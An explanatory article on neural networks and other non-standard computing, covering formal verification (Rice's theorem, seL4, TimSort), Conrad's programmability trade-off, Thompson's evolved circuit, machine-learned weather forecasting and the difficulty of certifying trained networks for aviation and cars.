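# Neural networks and other non-standard computing: what is gained in capability and lost in verifiability

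## What is non-standard computing, and what does it mean to verify a computer system?

A conventional computer program is a list of instructions that people write for a machine whose elementary operations (add, compare, copy, jump) have fixed, documented effects. Almost all software takes this form. Non-standard computing covers systems whose behaviour nobody writes out step by step for such a machine: neural networks that learn from examples, circuits produced by artificial evolution, and devices that compute directly with voltages, molecules or quantum states.

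The difference affects what people can know about a system before they use it. An engineer can follow a written program line by line and can sometimes prove mathematically that it does the right thing on every possible input. This is harder when nobody wrote the steps. Non-standard systems have still spread, because they do things that nobody has managed to program, such as recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, or because they do familiar things with less time, energy or material. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use, since a labelling error that would do little harm in a photo album can kill someone in a car's vision system.

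### A sorting routine and an image classifier

TimSort is a routine for sorting lists, and *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* (2019) names it as the default in Java, Python and Android. It finds stretches of the list that are already in order, called runs, records their lengths, and merges neighbouring runs until only one is left. Programmers decided every step, including which runs to merge and when, and anyone who doubts a step can read it. Success is also defined exactly. The output must hold the same items as the input, with no item smaller than the one before it. A tester can check any single output against that definition, and a mathematician can try to prove that the routine meets it for all lists.

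Nobody has written down comparable steps for telling whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. Engineers use a neural network instead, which is a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is the brightness values of the pixels. The formula is arranged in layers, each made up of many small units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs max(0, x), so a negative sum becomes zero and a positive one is unchanged. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer gives a score for each possible answer.

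Training sets the weights, which start out random. A training program feeds in a labelled photograph, measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this, often millions of times. People choose the examples, the number of layers and the measure of error, but not the weights. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that such networks are commonly seen as "programs that emerge from data via training".

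A very small network shows what the formula looks like. It has one input x and two ReLU units, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and its output is the first minus the second. The output is 0 when x is below 0, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 above 1. The graph has three straight pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on. Every ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, but a network with hundreds of units can have an astronomical number of them, which makes it hard to prove things about the network.

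Before engineers put the classifier to use, they can test it on photographs kept out of the training and count the mistakes. They cannot write the equivalent of "no item is smaller than the one before it", because no one has defined a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Cordeiro and colleagues add that in most cases even the inputs a network will receive in operation have no precise mathematical definition.

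Engineers can still state partial requirements exactly. The best known is robustness. A network f is robust around an input a if every input x within a small distance ε of a gives an output f(x) within a small distance δ of f(a). For an image classifier, this means that a slightly altered picture should get nearly the same scores. Robustness is useful, but it is a much weaker requirement than correctness, because a classifier that answers "no pedestrian" to every photograph meets it.

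### The main non-standard models

Zauner (2005), in *From Prescriptive Programming of Solid-State Devices to Orchestrated Self-organisation of Informed Matter*, gives a useful test for where conventional computing ends. People can program a machine only if they can foresee what its elementary operations will do, so the machine has to keep to "a fixed, finite user manual". To ensure that it does, designers suppress many of the ways its parts could interact. The models below relax this requirement at different points.

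- A trained neural network holds its behaviour in weights that a training procedure derived from examples.
- An evolved circuit is the product of a search that varies circuit layouts at random, tests each one, and keeps the best as the starting point for the next round. The search may exploit physical quirks of the chip that no designer would rely on.
- Analog hardware represents numbers as continuous quantities such as voltages or light intensities and lets physics do the arithmetic, so noise and temperature enter into the result.
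- Neuromorphic hardware imitates nerve cells: its units exchange brief pulses and keep memory and processing in the same place.
- Molecular computing stores information in molecules, for example strands of DNA, and computes through their binding and reacting.
- A quantum computer works on quantum states that can combine 0 and 1, and a measurement at the end gives one of several outcomes with some probability. People do write quantum programs operation by operation, but no one can inspect the state halfway through without disturbing it.

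Most neural networks run on ordinary chips under ordinary software, so it helps to distinguish the network from the system that runs it. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) points out that the software that runs a large language model has an unusually clear requirement: it must compute the next word fragment as a definite mathematical function of the weights and the preceding text. He and his colleagues have begun a project to prove that such software meets this requirement. If they succeed, users will know that the software computes the function correctly, but not whether the function gives good answers.

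### Specification, verification, validation and assurance

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real need. If a specification mistakenly calls for sorting names by character code, a routine can pass every verification and still put "Zola" ahead of "de Beauvoir", because capital letters have lower codes than lowercase ones. No proof can fully show that a specification serves the real need. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, observes that people's expectations of a system are inherently informal, so the most anyone can do is prove particular desirable properties of the specification.

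Verification by testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the specification. Donaldson recalls Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. Even a routine that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years.

Formal verification replaces test runs with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set. For large programs, people write these proofs using proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, which check each step mechanically.

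Assurance is the broadest of these terms. It means justified confidence, based on all the evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. That evidence can include proofs, tests, reviews and years of service. Aviation authorities ask for assurance rather than proof as such.

### Deterministic, predictable, explainable, verifiable

People discussing neural networks often confuse four properties. A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is predictable if a person can tell roughly what the output will be without running it. It is explainable if someone can give an understandable account of why it produced a given output. It is verifiable if someone can show that it meets a stated specification.

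A trained image classifier with fixed weights is deterministic, at least when the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order each time, but it is not predictable. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can alter its answer, and usually nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

A routine that shuffles a deck of cards with a true source of randomness is the reverse case. It is nondeterministic and unpredictable by design, but a programmer can explain it in a minute and prove that the shuffled deck always contains each of the 52 cards exactly once.

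Being able to explain every step does not guarantee a proof either. One simple procedure takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. A child can carry this out, but few people would guess that starting from 27 takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 on the way. Mathematicians have tried for most of a century to settle whether the procedure stops for every starting number, without success.

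A proof about a network also doesn't require an explanation of how the network works. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a benchmark network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, which turns five measurements into one of five pieces of advice. One of its engineers' requirements was that it never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Whether the network meets that requirement is a definite mathematical question about its formula, and someone could settle it without knowing what any one weight is for.

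### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that written programs are not verifiable by nature, so inherent verifiability cannot be what distinguishes them from trained networks. Rice's theorem applies to any question about what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No single procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program. Examples include "Does it ever crash?" and "Does it sort correctly?"

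Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program sorts correctly. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and then sorts its list by a method known to work. The new program sorts correctly exactly when P finishes, so we could use the tool to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so the tool cannot exist.

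Rice's theorem does not forbid proofs about particular programs. It does force a choice on anyone who builds a general verifier. A sound verifier never calls a false property proven. A complete one settles every case, given enough time. For all programs at once no verifier can be both, and a common compromise is a sound tool that sometimes raises false alarms. Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking an exhaustive check is possible, but Donaldson notes that the number of states a system can be in typically grows exponentially with the number of its components. A hundred on-off switches already have about 10³⁰ combinations. (An ordinary feed-forward ReLU network has no loops and always finishes, so the theorem does not touch it. Its trouble is the number of cases.)

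The sorting algorithm TimSort is an example. Java's version kept its record of runs in a fixed amount of space, which its programmers had calculated from a rule about the lengths of neighbouring runs, but the rule did not always hold. According to *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018), this was discovered only when researchers tried to prove the routine correct, failed, and then constructed a list that made it crash. Even in 2018 Java was reserving room for 49 runs, and the paper describes an input that needs 50. Such a list is unlikely to occur by accident. Still, people had chosen every step of this short, readable code, and a vast number of people relied on it, yet neither reading nor using it had exposed the mistake. The algorithm can be proved correct, and *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (2018) presents a C version with such a proof.

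### What it costs to prove a program: seL4

People can prove a substantial program correct if they design it for that purpose and are willing to pay for the work. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can make everything else fail. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel behaves exactly as specified.

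seL4 is small, at 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, where mainstream operating systems run to tens of millions of lines. The team kept it small on purpose and shaped it around the proof. They ran it on a single processor, because proofs about things happening at the same time are much harder. They kept interrupts switched off most of the time and moved decisions about memory out of the kernel. They also wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language close to mathematics, which a tool could translate into the proof assistant. The proof then went in two stages, from an abstract specification to the translated prototype and from there to the C code. Much of the labour went into more than 150 invariants, statements about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation.

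The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 23 for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and 9 into reusable tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives a higher total of about 25 person-years for design, coding and proof together. Changes to the kernel required further proof. One small new function took a day to write and less than a week to prove, but adding interrupts and a fuller treatment of memory led to one and a half to two person-years of new proof.

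In return, the team found errors in the C code that use had missed. Student projects and work on a second version had turned up 16 defects before the second stage of the proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no departure from the specification in the verified code since 2009. The foundation promotes the kernel, so it is not a neutral source, but it also reports defects over the same period in every class of code that the proofs left out. That difference is hard to explain by careful programming alone.

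The proof's developers openly state its limits. In 2009 it assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. According to Heiser, the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines but still cover only single-core operation, and the effort they require rises with the square of the specification's size. He thinks this effort is justifiable only for a component that very many systems will share.

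The effort required is now falling fast. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model small enough to run locally, and it proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) reported a much larger result that September in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel*. They used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines that runs on several processor cores at once. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the method. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, roughly 240 for every line of the kernel. It covers the individual machine instructions, which the original seL4 proof did not.

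The xv6 result also weakens the rule that only programs designed for verification can be verified, since nobody wrote xv6 with verification in mind, though the two researchers had to fix 11 bugs in it. Their theorem limits what the kernel can do wrong, but it does not guarantee that a program will ever finish its work or that data cannot leak from one program to another.

When proofs become easier to produce, the specification remains the weak point. Donaldson writes that a proof checker will reject a faulty proof but cannot catch a mistake in the statement being proved. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, for example, learned late in their project that their theorem about recovery after a power failure was empty, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had noted this in a long design document that neither of them had finished reading.

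## Why would giving up step-by-step programming make a computer more capable?

Chip designers work hard to keep the parts of a chip from affecting one another except through the intended wires. A signal should not leak from one wire into the next, and heat in one corner should not change a result in another. This isolation lets programmers rely on the chip's manual. Michael Conrad, a computer scientist at Wayne State University in Detroit, argued that it also wastes most of what the material could do. If he was right, a computer without such a manual could do more with the same amount of matter.

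### The price of a predictable machine

Conrad (1972) named two conditions that the parts of a general-purpose computer must meet. Each part must respond to its inputs in a definite way, and the behaviour of linked parts must follow from what each does alone and how they are linked. Programmers rely on both conditions whenever they put two instructions together. The proof that seL4 is correct also relies on them, because it derives the whole kernel's behaviour from the known effects of its individual statements.

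In the 1980s, Conrad analyzed what a computer loses by meeting these conditions. William Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming, quotes Conrad's 1988 chapter "The Price of Programmability" as calling a real system programmable if its user's manual is finite, the same test that Zauner uses. In *DNA as a vehicle for the self-assembly model of computing*, Conrad and Zauner (1998) call the interactions lost by making a system programmable a "vast unutilized computational resource".

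In *Conformation-Based Computing*, Conrad and Zauner (2003) claim that "programmability, efficiency, and evolutionary adaptability are incompatible", which they call the trade-off principle. They support the efficiency part by counting interactions. In a system of n particles, up to n² interactions could contribute to solving a problem. In a programmable system, a part must behave the same however many other parts the designer adds, so it can have only a fixed number of inputs, C. That leaves C × n usable interactions, or a fraction C/n of the total. In a grid where each part takes signals from four neighbours, the fraction is 4% with 100 parts and four in a million with a million parts. If the machine lets only K parts act at a time, the fraction is even smaller, at K/n².

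This calculation gives an upper limit on how much capability a computer could lose by being programmable, and the actual loss may be far smaller. It does not measure how many of the blocked interactions would help with any particular task, and many would presumably just add noise.

Step-by-step programs are also hard to adapt through evolution. A short program determines the response to a huge number of possible inputs, so changing one bit usually changes many responses at once, mostly for the worse. Evolution works by small random changes, and it fails if nearly all of them are disastrous. Changing one character of TimSort, for example, will probably stop it from running or make it sort wrongly. Proteins tolerate small changes better. They are long chains of amino acids that fold into a shape, and Conrad and Zauner point out that extra length and interchangeable amino acids make a mutated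 protein more likely to still work. This is one reason Conrad, in his 1985 article *On design principles for a molecular computer*, wanted to adapt protein enzymes for computing.

Neural networks have the same tolerance. A slight change to one weight normally changes the scores only slightly, so training can proceed in small steps.

### How many behaviours can a program describe?

Conrad's co-author Klaus-Peter Zauner also argues from the length of programs. Everything a machine does can be written as a table that lists the correct output for each possible input. With two input bits and one output bit, the table has four rows. The output in each row can be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables, one for each two-input logic gate.

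With n input bits and m output bits, the table has 2ⁿ rows of m bits each. There are 2 to the power m × 2ⁿ different tables, so a specification that can pick out any one of them needs m × 2ⁿ bits. Conrad and Zauner apply this to black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, about the size of one character on a screen. A yes/no judgement on such images could need a program of 10²⁰ gigabytes. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size for handwritten digits in machine-learning exercises, the figure is 2⁷⁸⁴ bits, or about 10²³⁶, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

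Some tables are compressible, meaning they have much shorter descriptions. "Is the image all black?" has the same answer in every row but one, so a single line of code covers it. Such tables are rare, because there are only 2ᵇ programs of b bits, and they can produce at most 2ᵇ different tables. Even for images of 3 by 3 pixels, there are 2⁵¹² possible yes/no tables, and programs of 100 bits can produce at most one in 10¹²⁴ of them. Conrad and Zauner conclude that the "general-purpose" computer is a specialised device for highly compressible tasks.

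The mathematics is correct but proves less than it seems to, because nearly all of those tables are noise. The answer for one image is unrelated to the answer for an almost identical one, and nobody wants a machine that computes such tables. By contrast, moving a picture one pixel to the left hardly ever changes the answer to "Is there a pedestrian?" Zauner (2005), in *Molecular Information Technology*, calls it "an open question" whether the incompressible tables are of any use. He thinks tables of limited compressibility are probably useful, since living things cope so well with ambiguous patterns.

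The count also applies to trained systems, because training also selects one table from all the possible ones, and it takes time. Zauner concedes that giving up programmability does not by itself increase the number of tables a system can implement, because the feasible length of training limits it. Conrad and Zauner say in their 1998 paper that adapting a classifier to an arbitrary grouping of its inputs is intractable for any known model of computation.

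A narrower claim still holds for some tables between the all-black rule and pure noise, those whose shortest description might run to millions of bits. A description that long fits easily in a computer's memory, but a programmer would have to supply every detail of it. Training gets those details from examples instead. Zauner cites the computer scientist Derek Partridge's 2000 article "Non-programmed computation" when he presents neural networks as a technology that has already given up programmability.

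### A circuit that nobody designed

Conrad's protein computers remained at the prototype stage, but an experiment soon showed that a search could make use of some of the interactions not described in the manual. Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, reported it in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells that a user can reconnect by loading a string of bits. The chip had 64 by 64 cells, of which he used a 10 by 10 corner, where each cell had wires only to its four nearest neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set what every cell did and where its signals went.

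Thompson's circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by timing the waves, but Thompson's had no clock and no components off the chip. A signal crossed a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the waves lasted about 100,000 times longer, and many people thought the task impossible with 100 cells.

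Thompson's program began with 50 random strings and loaded each in turn onto the real chip. It played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. It then kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones from the better performers, usually by splicing two together. Each bit in a new string also had a small chance of flipping, which changed 2.7 bits per string on average. Each test took about five seconds, and the whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

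No circuit in the first generation could do the task. The best one put out a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of measurement noise. By generation 220 the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output, and by generation 650 it responded differently to the two tones. At generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, although rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100.

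Thompson's earlier attempts used a scoring rule that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and they failed. The search needed a score that rewarded very small improvements, as Conrad's argument about adaptability would suggest.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. His program held the output of one randomly chosen cell constant, left it that way if performance did not suffer, and moved on to another. When the effects were too small for the program to detect, he watched the oscilloscope himself. He found 32 cells that could not be held constant without harming performance. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. One of them had two live connections passing through it, but its own output was not used anywhere, and holding that output constant still damaged performance severely. Thompson suggested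 that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

The wiring diagram therefore could not explain the circuit. The chip's designers meant its transistors to be fully on or fully off, and digital engineers avoid any arrangement that leaves them in between. The search had no such rule and selected whatever raised the score. Thompson noted that designing such a circuit on paper would mean solving equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon in it, which is why engineers split a design into parts and restrict how the parts interact.

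The circuit also depended on its surroundings. During evolution the chip's case was at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker on one of the tones. When he loaded the final generation into a different corner of the same chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit from that generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

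The 1996 paper describes no test of the circuit on a second chip, though popular retellings often say it failed on others. Thompson thought failure likely because every chip has slightly different delays. He proposed evolving later circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures, so that only robust designs would score well.

The experiment supports Conrad's argument by showing that at least some of the interactions outside the manual can do useful work. It does not show how much silicon they save. Thompson thought it reasonable to say that a human designer would need significantly more, but he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong, and he built no conventional circuit for comparison.

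### Image recognition and weather forecasting

Neural networks produced the gains that brought trained systems into wide use. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered one in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Allowed five guesses per photograph, the Toronto network missed the right answer on 15.3% of the test photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The runner-up was also partly trained, but people had designed the visual features it measured, such as the directions of edges, while the Toronto network learned its features in training. By 2015 the winning error rate was below 4%.

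Before neural networks became the standard method, nobody had a good program for recognising objects in photographs. Weather forecasting is a harder test because meteorologists already have a good program. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and applies the equations for motion, heat and moisture to advance every cell a few minutes at a time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has been improving its model, the IFS, for decades. On 25 February 2025, ECMWF put a neural network called the AIFS into service alongside the IFS. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) explains that such networks learn by advancing the atmosphere from one recorded state to the next.

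The network now forecasts better than the physics-based model, the IFS, on most measures. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, put its errors typically 5–15% below those of the IFS in the medium range, which runs to about 15 days ahead. For rain and snow the gain is half a day to a day, so at best a six-day forecast from the network is about as good as a five-day forecast from the IFS. The network also places tropical cyclones more accurately, but it tends to make them too weak, and its errors in storm intensity are generally larger. A second version went live on 12 May 2026, and ECMWF (2026) reports that it also forecasts ocean waves and snow cover better than the IFS. These figures are ECMWF's own, but it built both systems and has little reason to understate the older one's performance.

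The savings in time and energy are much larger than the gain in accuracy. ECMWF says that the ensemble version of the AIFS, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is, runs more than 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about 1,000 times less energy. Part of the saving comes from a coarser grid. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the network works on a grid of 31 km and the IFS on one of 9 km, so the network has only about a twelfth as many points to cover on each level of the atmosphere. The energy figure also leaves out the energy used to train the network. Most of the saving remains after allowing for both.

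The American weather agency NOAA has had similar results with AIGFS, a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast network that it retrained partly on its own data (NOAA, 2025). insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based GFS needs.

These networks still depend on physics-based models. The AIFS learned largely from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced with a physics-based model, and each new forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere that the physics-based system produces from observations. This dependence complicates upgrades. When ECMWF prepared the IFS upgrade of May 2026, the existing ensemble network performed worse on starting data from the new version, so ECMWF retuned the network and had to release both upgrades on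 the same day.

Written rules can also improve a trained model. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the network's rain forecasts improved substantially with added physical constraints. In NOAA's initial tests, an ensemble that combines network and physics forecasts consistently did better than either kind alone.

### Where the gain comes from

Nobody has proved Conrad's principle, which he supports with an argument that a system must lose efficiency or adaptability to gain programmability, and there are no agreed units for either quantity in it. Conrad and Zauner themselves qualify the principle, saying that a programmable machine could in principle simulate a flexible, evolvable system, but that the computation required would severely limit how much adaptability survived.

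Today's neural networks are simulations of this kind. The Toronto network and the weather models all run on conventional chips, whose elementary operations are well documented. Simulation does require the extra computation that Conrad and Zauner expected, but chips became fast enough to make it practical. In 2003 they also saw no reason for networks to keep using uniform, predictable parts once programmability was gone. Engineers have mostly kept them, and Thompson's experiment suggests why. A weather centre can copy a file of weights to another computer and get practically the same forecasts, whereas his circuit lost accuracy when he moved it elsewhere on the same chip.

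The principle combines two changes that can be made separately. One can give up predictable hardware, as Thompson did, or keep it and give up only the writing of the program. The large measured gains come from the second change. The AIFS saves energy because training found a calculation with far fewer steps between today's weather and next week's. Its savings cannot come from interactions that a programmable chip would suppress, because it runs on programmable chips. This leaves open whether analog or quantum hardware can add a gain of its own.

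Zauner's count explains part of the gain, though not in the way he first presents it. A network's behaviour has to fit into its weights, so a trained network is a compressed description of that behaviour. The Toronto network took in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 1.2 million bits. A full table of its behaviour would have 2 to the power 1.2 million rows, but its 60 million weights took up only about 240 megabytes. In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers have trained a network specifically to replace a large lookup table. Networks are therefore still limited to compressible tasks, but they can do some that programmers had not managed to program.

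Training can set far more detail than programmers write by hand. The C code of seL4, which took about two person-years to design and write, comes to about a quarter of a megabyte at 30 characters a line. The weights of the 2012 network take up roughly 900 times as much space, and a computer with two graphics processors set them in less than a week. Much of that space is probably spare, since a smaller set of numbers could do the same job. But under Conrad and Zauner's argument about adaptability, the spare space is useful because it lets the network tolerate small changes, and training consists of small changes. This part of the principle fits modern networks better than the count of interactions does.

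A short, readable program for recognising pedestrians may still exist. The only evidence against it is that capable people spent decades looking for one and did not find it.

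## What is lost when a trained network replaces a program?

When engineers check a written program, they assume that a person chose each step for a reason. DO-178C, a civil aviation software standard, sets out these checks and requires more evidence the more harm a failure could do, from Level E (no effect on safety) to Level A (potentially catastrophic). At the stricter levels, developers must show that the code implements every requirement, that every piece of code serves a requirement, and that tests have exercised the code's structure. A trained network cannot pass some of these checks, and it passes others so easily that the result means little.

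### Tracing code to requirements

Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, write that engineers can account for every line of conventional aircraft code by linking it to the requirements, but that they lose this link when training sets a network's parameters. Suppose a horn is required to sound if an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. In a conventional program, a reviewer can find the line that compares the altitude with 500 and the line that sounds the horn. The reviewer can also start from the code and look for lines that no requirement explains. Such a line may do something nobody asked for, so someone has to justify it or delete it.

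The 2012 ImageNet network used most of its 60 million weights for every answer, so nobody could point to one group of weights that recognised school buses and another that recognised tigers. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that the standard's traceability objectives are "not achievable" for a trained model.

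Dmitriev and colleagues also consider avoiding the problem by treating the weights as a data file. Aviation rules already let developers load tables and databases that change a program's behaviour without changing its code. But developers must verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, which Dmitriev and colleagues think is impossible for a large network. Their own solution works only for software at Level D, the second-lowest level, where the standard does not require tracing down to the detail that the weights represent.

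### Examples in place of a specification

Tracing also needs requirements to trace to. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, assumes that engineers have fully specified a component before they build it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which leaves out someone in a wheelchair, whom a car must also avoid. The white paper suggests writing "person" instead, but that also covers the passengers of every other car, and it still doesn't describe what a person looks like at night, half hidden by a van.

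Vidot and colleagues point out that nobody can describe in words every way a runway can look in all weather and light, through an imperfect camera. Engineers instead collect millions of images, hoping the examples will cover what the written requirement leaves out. The images then act as the specification, though *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) notes that such a specification is not mathematically precise. It also observes that components that control a vehicle usually do have exact requirements, even when engineers train them from data. Perception therefore lacks an exact specification because of the nature of the task, whatever method engineers use.

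Examples make a poor specification for other reasons too. Some may be mislabeled, and they don't specify what the network should do in the cases they leave out. A close fit to the examples doesn't verify the network either, because training adjusts the network until it fits. Some requirements can't be expressed as examples at all. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, robustness is a statement about every input near a given one, including inputs that appear in no data set. A network therefore can't learn it from data alone, and somebody has to state it separately.

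### Reviewing and changing one part

Engineers manage large programs by dividing them into parts. A reviewer of the part of TimSort that merges two runs needs to know only what goes in and what should come out. *Safety critical neural networks* (Morgan and Austin, 1995) observed that a network can be one component of a larger system but is itself hard to divide into useful components. It has layers and units, but no document states what a given unit's output should mean. The later layers have adapted to whatever the earlier ones produce. Interpretability researchers look for such meanings after training, so far with partial success.

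The same entanglement makes it hard to change a network's output for some inputs without changing it for others. The two-unit network from the first section outputs max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which equals 1 for every x above 1. Suppose its engineers want it to give 0.55 instead of 0.5 at x = 0.5, and further training achieves this by raising the weight on the first unit's output from 1 to 1.1. At x = 100, the network now gives 110 − 99 = 11 instead of 1. A programmer could have written a correction that applies only between 0 and 1 and been sure that nothing else had changed. After retraining a network, engineers have to test everything again, and in this case a test set with inputs from 0 to 1 would miss the errors above 1.

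### Code coverage

Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have reached. The simplest measure is statement coverage, the share of statements that at least one test executes. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires a stricter measure called MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage). If a program opens a valve only when the pressure is high and the pump is off, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. Code that the tests never reach may mean that a requirement or a test is missing, or that the program contains something nobody asked for.

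These measures give almost no information about a neural network. The code that runs it is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies max(0, x) in the same way for every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, running a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code.

A ReLU network's output depends on which of its units are on. A network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and each pattern that occurs gives one linear piece of the network's function. A million tests can reach at most a million patterns, but code coverage reaches 100% after the first test.

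Most of those patterns cannot occur. In the two-unit network, the second unit cannot be on while the first is off, so only three of the four patterns exist. A single layer of 300 units that receives five inputs can produce at most about 20 billion patterns. This is still far more than anyone tests one by one, and networks with several layers can have many more.

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring the share of units that at least one test switches on, which they called neuron coverage. A single input executed all the code but switched on fewer than 10% of the units. Their tool, DeepXplore, takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image step by step until the networks disagree and more units switch on. Disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the image. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One steering network correctly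 turned left on a bend but turned right into the guardrail when the tool darkened the image slightly.

Those errors were real, but neuron coverage may not have helped to find them. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites experiments in which searches found fewer test inputs when they also aimed for neuron coverage. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted MC/DC itself to networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compared several of these measures and reported that it was still unclear which, if any, shows that a network has been well tested.

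### Adversarial examples and unfamiliar inputs

Without a specification or a useful measure of coverage, engineers rely mostly on the error rate on held-out examples, which has a sound statistical basis. If a car's future camera views come from the same source as 10,000 randomly chosen test photographs, there is less than one chance in a thousand that the measured error rate is off by more than two percentage points. The error rate can still be misleading in two ways.

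An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the network gets it wrong. To make one with an image, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the score of a wrong answer, then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises that score. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights.

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google proposed a simple explanation of why tiny shifts are enough to change a network's output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A simple score might multiply each value by either 0.01 or −0.01 and add the results. If an attacker moves every value by one step in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 1,505. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves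 by about 4. A real network is more complicated, but within any one of its linear pieces it is a weighted sum of this kind.

This also explains why ordinary testing rarely finds such inputs. The measured error rate can be accurate for natural photographs even if nearly every photograph has a misclassified neighbour that no camera would happen to produce. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the problem as unresolved. A common partial remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on examples altered in the most harmful ways that can be found. For some networks, a proof can also rule out harmful alterations around a particular input.

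Unfamiliar inputs can cause failures even without an attacker. The measured error rate is then unreliable because the system meets inputs that its examples did not represent. Pei and colleagues mention a Tesla on Autopilot that crashed into a trailer after failing to recognise its white side against a bright sky, and they say that Tesla's test set contained no such case. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives two reasons to expect more such failures. Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative data set contains few of them, and conditions on the road drift away from the training data over time.

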